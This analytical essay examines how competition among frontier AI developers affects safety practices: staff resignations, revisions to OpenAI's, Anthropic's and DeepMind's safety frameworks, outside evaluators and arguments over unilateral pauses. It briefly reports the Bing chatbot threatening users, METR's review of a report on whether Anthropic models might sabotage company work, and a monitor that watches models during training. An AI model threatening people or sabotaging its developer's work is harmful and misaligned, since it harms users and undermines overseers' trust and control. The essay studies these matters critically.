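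OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it was making sure its models would not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. That decision is evidence against the idea that OpenAI will launch anything, but it doesn't fully answer Robinson's objection to a way of working in which safety depends on finding each fault in time.

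The four disagree about how bad things already are and what is to blame. Only Coxon emphasizes the belief that no rival would act responsibly. But Benton and Robinson both defend the people they worked with. Benton says many of his colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of what they are building, and Robinson calls his colleagues at OpenAI smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". All of this fits better with sincere people working in companies whose pace they don't feel able to change than with cynical staff inventing a danger to sell products.

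Coxon described that feeling to Time magazine, in a passage that Bengio quotes. He spoke of "almost resignation" among colleagues who accept that the race is happening and think the best they can do is concentrate on their own work and make it as safe as possible. Such people may keep working hard without believing that their company ought to win.

### The case for staying and the case for leaving

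Like Amodei, Carlsmith thinks a frontier developer can do good by setting an example and sharing credible evidence of danger. He concludes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without it. He admits he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

Carlsmith's decision to join an AI developer didn't depend on believing that the company does more good than harm. He thinks someone can do good inside an institution that does harm on balance. If a company raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and one safety researcher there would lower it by 0.01 points, the world would be better off without the company. But as long as the company exists and the researcher's presence doesn't help it grow, the researcher should take the job. The condition about growth is doubtful. Carlsmith himself worries that when people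 like him join, the public may trust the company more than it deserves.

He also answers the view that people worried about AI should campaign to restrain it from outside. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that a slowdown mostly gives more time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He is franker about the danger than most defenders of AI companies. He writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of helping to cause humanity's extinction or loss of power, that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that everyone who works at Anthropic should face this directly.

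Bengio agrees with much of that but reaches the opposite conclusion. He grants that staff at frontier developers have far more information and resources than the public, and he says he isn't passing judgement on those who stay. But he thinks safety work at these companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He therefore tells people who truly prioritise safety to leave.

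He also rejects the claim that America must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely, so it makes little difference who reaches it first. Carlsmith is also pessimistic about every company's plan, but he thinks the differences between companies still matter somewhat. Much of their disagreement is about how large those differences are, and neither offers a way to measure them.

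In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He writes that organisations like his lack "time, and people like you", so his letter is also a recruitment pitch, and it uses a version of the closing-window argument. His interest in recruiting doesn't make the letter wrong. The existence of LawZero also answers a practical objection to leaving, since researchers who quit now have somewhere else to do safety research.

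The effect of leaving depends on who goes and how many go with them. If one careful safety researcher leaves quietly and someone less careful takes over, the company probably becomes slightly more dangerous. If hundreds leave together, the company may be unable to replace them, and governments would notice. A single resignation can also attract a lot of attention, as Coxon's did when his post drew more than 115 million views, but people who resign later can't count on the same response. According to Talking Points Memo, Robinson acknowledged that announcing one's resignation from an AI company has become something of a cliché.

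Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims while still working at Anthropic. Because they had stayed, their statements made it much harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. But they were responding to his post, and might not have spoken so bluntly that week if he hadn't quit.

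## How competition is used to excuse shortcuts and weaken safety rules

Few people at frontier developers think safety tests are pointless, but someone who values a test can still agree to shorten it because a rival is about to release a model. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described this kind of exception in a 1957 paper on juvenile delinquents. They argued that most delinquents accept that stealing is wrong but learn excuses that make a particular theft seem acceptable. One excuse is the appeal to higher loyalties. A boy who helps his friends rob a shop may still believe in the law, but he thinks he owes more to his friends.

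The psychologist Albert Bandura later developed a broader theory called moral disengagement. People usually avoid doing what they think is wrong because they would feel guilty, and Bandura listed eight ways they escape the guilt without giving up their standards. In one, moral justification, they tell themselves that a harmful act serves a good cause. They can also compare the act with something worse, or share responsibility among so many people that nobody feels responsible.

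The sentences in quotation marks below are inventions, not quotations from anyone at an AI company.

| Excuse | Invented example | When it would be a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "If we lose this month, people who don't care about safety will control the future." | A month really matters that much, and the test would remove less risk than the delay adds |
| Favourable comparison | "We tested for a week. They wouldn't have tested at all." | A week was long enough to find the serious faults |
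| Diffused responsibility | "Four teams signed off on this, so it isn't my call." | At least one team had the time and the authority to say no |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "The policy says wait, but my duty is to the mission." | The people who wrote the policy hadn't foreseen this case, and waiting would do more harm |

The last column matters because Bandura's theory doesn't distinguish an excuse from a good reason. A firefighter who breaks down a door also damages property for a good cause. We would have to show that breaking the door was wrong before calling it moral disengagement.

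Some evidence suggests that such excuses affect behaviour. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, students chose how strong an electric shock to give people who had made bad decisions. (The shocks weren't real.) Students who thought the shock would be the average of three people's choices chose stronger shocks than students who thought they alone were setting it. In 2012 Celia Moore and her colleagues published a questionnaire that measures how readily people accept excuses of this kind. Supervisors and co-workers reported that employees who scored high behaved less ethically.

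A questionnaire can't show whether the excuse led to the misconduct or followed it. Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes noted this problem in their 2005 review of nearly fifty years of research on Sykes and Matza's theory. At an AI company, arguing against an excuse might prevent a shortcut if the excuse comes first, but even an excuse made afterwards can make the next shortcut easier.

### Moral licensing

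A company that has done a lot for safety might also feel entitled to an exception. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the idea that people who have just done something good feel freer to do something bad. In the best-known experiments, published by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, people who had just picked a woman or a Black applicant for one job were more willing to say that another job would suit a man or a white person better. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and her colleagues asked people to write about themselves using flattering words like "generous", unflattering words like "selfish", or neutral words. Those who used flattering words then gave an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for the neutral group and $5.30 for those who used unflattering words.

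Irene Blanken and her colleagues tried three times to reproduce Sachdeva's charity result, with 105, 150 and 940 people, and failed each time. In 2015 Blanken and two co-authors combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the evidence in 2019, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero. A later analysis by Amanda Rotella and her colleagues found more licensing when participants knew that someone was watching, which suggests that people may be relying on their reputation more than on a clear conscience.

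The effect is therefore small at best, and nobody has tested it on companies, so using it to explain a decision at Anthropic or OpenAI would be a mistake. The reasoning does appear in public, though. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei set Anthropic's sacrifices for safety against its faults. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic was, so its whole record was a fair answer. That record would be a poor answer to someone asking whether a particular model was safe to release, because supporting a good law in California doesn't make the model safer.

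### Three decisions in 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. That April the newspaper reported on an internal message in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry "about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run because it started first.

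The newspaper also reported that Microsoft employees had warned in writing that such a chatbot could spread disinformation, and critics inferred that the company had knowingly put speed ahead of safety. The message shows a senior person telling colleagues to accept faults in order to be first, but it doesn't show which faults he meant or that anyone skipped a test because of it. He was arguably right about Bing, because Microsoft soon fixed the worst behaviour. The same advice would be disastrous for a model that could help someone make a virus, because fixing the model afterwards wouldn't undo an outbreak.

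OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. One of the newspaper's sources said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the team that ran the tests said anonymously that a week had been enough to finish them, but that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

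Both sides therefore agree that the tests were rushed, but disagree about whether it mattered. The Wall Street Journal reported in September, citing people familiar with the matter, that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference. OpenAI didn't give that reason when it launched the model. The Journal also reported that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its own assessment, published that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as a medium risk, which its rules permitted.

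In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and their complaint cites the compressed testing. OpenAI denies responsibility. The hurried tests were for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so more time might not have revealed how the model would treat a suicidal teenager. The week in May was perhaps not exceptional. The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

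Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the week of the GPT-4o launch. He and Ilya Sutskever had led a team working on how to control superintelligence. In 2023, OpenAI had promised this work a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its promised share.

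Leike didn't mention a rival in his statement, though people often cite it as evidence that racing damages safety. A company with no competitors might also neglect research that earns nothing. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but he complained before announcing the move. Of these cases, only Schillace's message gives competition as the reason in the words of someone involved. Unnamed sources gave that motive for GPT-4o, and critics inferred it in Leike's case.

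### The promise to help a rival

Changes to written rules are easier to study than shortcuts taken in a rush, because anyone can compare the old text with the new one. The most unusual rule about rivals was in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which promised to help a careful project that came close to AGI first: "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

OpenAI would have had to judge a rival careful enough at the point when it had the most to lose by no longer competing. It was a nonprofit with no products in 2018, but by early 2026 it had investors who had paid for a share of its future profits. By then, one could also argue that Anthropic met the condition, since it was a safety-focused company at the frontier and Amodei had predicted extremely powerful AI within a year or two. OpenAI replaced the Charter's principles without ever announcing that a rival had met the condition.

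The promise to assist a rival would have been hard to keep even with good intentions, because if each company thinks it is the only careful one, none will find a rival that deserves the help.

### Clauses that let a company relax

Under OpenAI's later safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. High capability means that a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical capability means that it creates an unprecedented danger.

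To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI's announcement summarized the addition as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The full conditions are stricter than the line suggests. A rival's safeguards are mostly secret, so OpenAI might struggle to confirm anything rigorously. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet, because the rival has already raised that risk. If terrorists can already get help from the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that a second such model adds little risk.

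A rival could also influence OpenAI's safeguards without anyone invoking the clause. When the company's safety advisers decide whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, they routinely consider, among other things, the risk from models that other companies have already released. If OpenAI lowers a standard as a result, the framework doesn't require it to say so publicly.

Google DeepMind put a similar condition on its whole framework in February 2025. It described its safety measures as recommendations for the industry, said they would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption "may depend on whether" others did the same. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because Google DeepMind didn't promise to announce an exception or to stay more careful than the rival that prompted it.

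### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once looked much firmer. In the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

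Anthropic's promise had always included an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have had to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

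Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept all its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But it dropped the commitment to pause and moved some future protections, such as security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, into its industry recommendations.

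Anthropic's main argument is that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive put it more bluntly, telling Time magazine, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

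In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

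These are good reasons to say the old policy wasn't working, but they don't all support dropping the pause. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is usually a reason for more caution, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The RAND finding shows that Anthropic couldn't promise to build such security, but it could still have promised not to build a model that needed it, as the old rule implied. Only the argument about rivals explains why Anthropic would go ahead without the safeguards.

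Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Such a rule can also make a company slow to find evidence that a threshold has been crossed.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic replaced the general commitment with narrower ones in an appendix about competitors. If it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor that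 has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument.

In the appendix, Anthropic's commitment to delay does not apply when the company is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless, even if the rest are careful. By Anthropic's own account of the industry, that situation is the most likely one, and it is also the most dangerous.

Anthropic can also go ahead when it is unsure about its competitors. Under this appendix, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about them, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The burden of proof falls on those who want to wait, as it did the night before the Challenger launch. The people who judge the evidence also have the incentive to distrust rivals that Zarkesh described, and a low opinion of OpenAI would free Anthropic from having to wait.

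One of the new commitments instead uses competition to strengthen safety, making the "race to the top" a rule. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, and the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the appendix.

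### What GovAI's researchers and other critics made of it

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more positively. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they believe less has changed than it seems.

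They are more worried about imitation, because eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some could cite its change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. They also point out that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation, and they think its efforts fall short of that.

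In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He sums up the consequence by asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The outsiders' complaint is reasonable even though the exception was there all along. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons, but they agree that the company let people believe the pause was binding and failed to correct them.

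Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks the companies created the problem they now cite. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he says they have stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism is fairer to some companies than to others, and it only partly fits Anthropic, which has a mixed record on California's AI bills.

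### How one defection can loosen every rule

Suppose we could measure safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100. Five companies are at 80, and each has a rule that lets it relax if a rival does, as long as it stays more careful than that rival. A sixth company then releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 40. Each of the five may now drop to 41. A condition like OpenAI's, that it must stay "more protective", limits how far each company can lower its safeguards but not how many can do so at once.

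Mistakes about a rival's safeguards can make this worse, and secrecy between companies makes such mistakes likely. Suppose two companies' safeguards both score 80, but each company thinks the other's are 10 points weaker than they are. The first believes its rival is at 70 and drops to 71. The rival sees this as 61 and drops to 62. The first sees that as 52 and drops to 53. Both have weakened their safeguards, though neither was reckless or meant to be less careful than the other.

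Each step would also look defensible to the people taking it, because they could say, and would believe, that their company was still the more careful one (Bandura's favourable comparison).

Companies may keep safeguards that their rules allow them to relax, contrary to the assumption in these examples. Safeguards have other supporters, including customers, insurers and the staff who built them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of its clause, and Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections in February. So far, the clauses have more clearly weakened companies' promises about the future than their current practices.

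### A rule that no company can afford to keep

The best defence of the new policies is that a rule doesn't protect anyone if companies can't realistically keep it. Williams and Freund describe three choices that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have left the frontier to less careful developers. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have admitted the problem, dropped the promise and published more about the dangers. They prefer the last option, because they think it is better for a company to be honest than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow.

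An example with invented numbers shows when they would be right. Suppose a strict rule would remove 5 points of risk if the company kept it, but the chance of that is only 10%. The rule would then remove 0.5 points of risk on average. A looser rule that removes 1 point and has a 90% chance of being kept would remove 0.9 on average, so it is better. If the chance of keeping the strict rule were 20%, it would remove 1 point on average and be slightly better than the looser one.

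A company is more likely to follow a safety rule if it has publicly promised to, because breaking the promise is embarrassing and employees can hold their managers to it. Announcing that the rule is unrealistic makes the company less likely to follow it.

Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that the situation in which careless rivals race past a company that has paused "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the rule before following it had done the company much harm. That was more honest than waiting for the crisis and then finding an excuse, but nobody learned whether Anthropic could have kept its promise. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their work for safety reasons, which suggests that they can withstand at least short delays.

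Some evidence for Anthropic's pessimism came within days. After it refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut back its use of Claude. Axios reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours later. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but the department still found another supplier, as the replacement argument would predict.

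### Triggers written in advance

A rule is harder to bend if a company has written down beforehand what triggers it and what happens next. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, if a model reached Critical capability, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, as the AI Lab Watch blog noted at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

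On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It paused the work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level.

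The trigger clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company acted on a suspicion before it had proof, told the public the day after reaching its conclusion, and accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. But it wrote the safeguards when the model already existed and a release was approaching. It followed its own rule only if the requirements it drew up that month count as having "specified" a Critical standard, and OpenAI was the only judge of that.

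A smaller rule from the same month is better designed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's models during training. If the system raises an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule therefore treats uncertainty as a reason to stop, which is the reverse of Anthropic's appendix on competitors. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the work it monitors.

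OpenAI has since proposed a broader requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28). It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls its guidelines early and says it is still working on a framework to put them into practice.

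### Reasons published for each exception

No company can foresee everything, so even a good rule will need exceptions. A company that has to explain each exception in public will probably make fewer, and outsiders can check the explanation later.

Anthropic's new policy places some checks on using competition as a justification. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are already creating the same danger, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's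 public mission.

Requiring managers to put the argument about rivals in writing, where others can attack it, is an improvement on an exception in a footnote. The requirement would be stronger if each exception had an end date. A company that relaxes a safeguard because of a rival's model should have to restore it once the rival improves, but neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's appendix sets such a deadline.

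The reports still depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They suggest that it make more unconditional promises that would burden it little, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work.

### What outside evaluators have been able to see

An outsider could check whether a company's reasons match what happened. METR, an independent evaluator, has worked with frontier developers for longer than most, and its access has grown slowly. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before release, but it couldn't train the model further to bring out hidden abilities and never received the final version. In August 2025, OpenAI let METR see some of GPT-5's reasoning and answered questions about its training, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve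 METR's report before publication.

That autumn, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. In a published review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. In October 2026, Mowshowitz described METR as again questioning a risk report's methods while affirming that the risk was low. Criticism like this is more useful than approval alone, because the reasoning may fail for the next model.

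Anthropic's policy sets fairly generous terms for such reviews. Reviewers see everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold. They have 30 days to comment and may publish their concerns about the company as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic said none of its models required one yet, though it was already running trials.

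Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic agreed to admit in the autumn of 2026, could learn things that a reviewer of finished documents can't. An outsider with an employee's access during GPT-4o's launch could have seen whether managers chose the date before the tests began, and whether anyone asked for more time. With access at several companies, evaluators could also tell each one how careful the others were, without revealing technical secrets. That would help prevent a spiral in which companies become less careful because they underestimate how careful the others are.

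Access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything, and a company that invites them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a criticism. It is also difficult to find people without ties to the companies, because the field is small and people in it change employers often. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to work at METR. Anthropic's rules for external review exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with an employee, so some of the people who know the company best can't review it.

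## The case for and against one company pausing

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its main reason was that a company that stopped alone would leave frontier development to less careful ones. A unilateral pause means that one company stops or slows capabilities work without a promise that others will follow. Almost no one who runs an AI company defends this, but by that definition both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work by the end of that summer.

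### Why companies reject a pause

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that a company needs a lead and some market power to afford close monitoring of a model and delays when something looks wrong. If the leading companies paused, their rivals would catch up, and companies would then take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.) Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years, so anyone who agrees with him would expect a pause now to prevent very little.

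A careful company that paused would also lose some of its influence on researchers and governments. The worry that an authoritarian state might take the lead applies to a pause by the whole United States, since OpenAI and Google would still be competing with China if Anthropic stopped.

The time gained by a pause might also be wasted. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 for this reason. But he also wrote that researchers could now use the time well, so by his own account the objection no longer applies.

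In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, which concern authoritarian states, AI's benefits and the possibility of building it safely, but all of them are about whether stopping is desirable. A single company can stop if its chief executive orders it, so Amodei was probably thinking of the whole field when he called it infeasible.

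He wants pacing, in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This differs from a pause partly in degree. A rule that held back every new model for two years would fit his description of pacing, but most people would call it a pause.

Some people fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that short-term progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum. Investors scare easily, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which nobody wants to fund AI. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this worry hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If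 AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. A single company would risk more by pausing than the whole field would, though, because its investors could move their money to a rival.

A company that paused could also lose staff to competitors. An older forum post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, points out that a pause achieves little if angry capabilities researchers break it in secret or leave to speed up another company. It suggests warning researchers well in advance, giving them other projects, or offering them several years of paid time off. These measures would be expensive, but a company that spends billions on chips could afford them.

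### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers at AI companies, set off a long argument with an essay called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA's supporters believe that any company that takes alignment seriously must stop, whatever its rivals do. They also believe that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for other countries.

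Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause by everyone, including governments. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of surviving lies in Plan C, which covers everything else. In the version of Plan C he defends, the companies most concerned about alignment stay ahead. When the next step would be really dangerous, they agree to stop, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

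Plan C needs careful companies that have a lead and employ worried people. If those companies stop now and those people quit, and Plan A then fails, only the careless will be left. Alexander concludes that SURA would badly damage Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A, and he doubts it would even improve those odds.

An example with invented numbers shows what his conclusion depends on. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening, and humanity would then have a 90% chance of surviving. Without a pause, we have a 60% chance if careful companies lead and 40% if careless ones do. With the careful companies in front, our overall chance is

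0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

If the careful companies stop and the chance of a global pause becomes *x*, our overall chance is 90% × *x* + 40% × (1 − *x*). To reach 66%, *x* has to be 52%. Stopping would have to more than double the chance of a global pause, which is a lot to expect from one company's example.

But suppose careful leaders would raise our chance only to 45%. Our overall chance is then 54% if they stay in front, and stopping is better if it raises the odds of a global pause from 20% to above 28%. Someone who doubts that Anthropic's care would make much difference to superintelligence can therefore accept all of Alexander's reasoning and still want Anthropic to stop.

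Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for the failure of Plan A and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks it applies to the world as a whole, not to each person. A few resignations could draw attention to the danger without emptying the careful companies, and he expects moderate versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure. He also puts the burden of proof on the people who continue, writing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

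### How long is the lead?

Plan C works only if the company has a lead it can use. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. If CA23 is right, the plan would provide less than a twelfth of even the shortest time Amodei hopes for.

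A defender could reply that AI will be doing most of the research by then, so a month could produce far more alignment work than it does today. Lifland has considered the companies' hopes of using AI for safety research and still doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from a confident answer. Nobody can test the defender's claim yet, because the AI that would do the research doesn't exist.

The length of the lead also depends on which companies count as careful. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may be a few weeks, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped together, the relevant lead would be over Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, and it would probably be longer. Lifland notes, however, that the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks necessary. The three companies would also have to reach an agreement under extreme pressure, when each had the most to gain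 by cheating, and Alexander accepts that it might fail.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a better version, in which a frontier developer announces that it has stopped its large training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the researchers to alignment or product improvement instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

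A pause by one company is easier than a pause across the industry because the company sets the terms. Managers can fit it to their existing teams and projects and make it stricter later, with other companies' help. Acting alone also avoids conflict with competition law, which generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

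A limited pause needs much less optimism about rivals. If *B* is how many points of risk the world avoids when rivals follow, and *C* is how many points the pause adds when they don't, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that they follow is greater than

*C*/(*B* + *C*)

Suppose *B* is 5. If a company gives up the frontier for good and this adds 2 points, the chance has to be above 29%. If the company loses only two months and this adds 0.3 points, the chance has to be above about 6%.

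However, the two kinds of pause may not be equally persuasive. A rival that knows the pause will end in two months has a reason to keep quiet and use the time. If the short pause had only a 4% chance of attracting followers, it would also fail the test. A short pause may also be hard to repeat, since a company that gained nothing from its first pause would find it harder to convince its staff and investors to accept a second.

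People who reject a unilateral pause often say that a company should promise to pause if others do. This seems the obvious solution in a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, but Irving argues that such a promise is not necessarily easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. To keep it, a company must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have slowed, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. His own plan has a similar weakness, because a company that has paused must also judge whether others have followed. Since that company has already stopped, however, uncertainty at first prolongs its pause, whereas under a conditional promise it prolongs the race.

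In an interview recorded that June for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI development if they agreed to. He meant the heads of the companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He added that none of the chief executives wanted to hear this: "They only want to do the non-unilateral things."

He also thought a pause would hurt the economy less than people fear. Businesses have hardly begun to learn what existing models can do, and he expected growth from those models to continue for years even if nobody trained another. He admitted that better models would be more useful, so a pause involves a trade-off. If he is right, a company could probably also keep earning money during a pause, but only while customers were content with its existing models. Many of them would leave if a rival released a much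 better one.

### Every side thinks it is the good one

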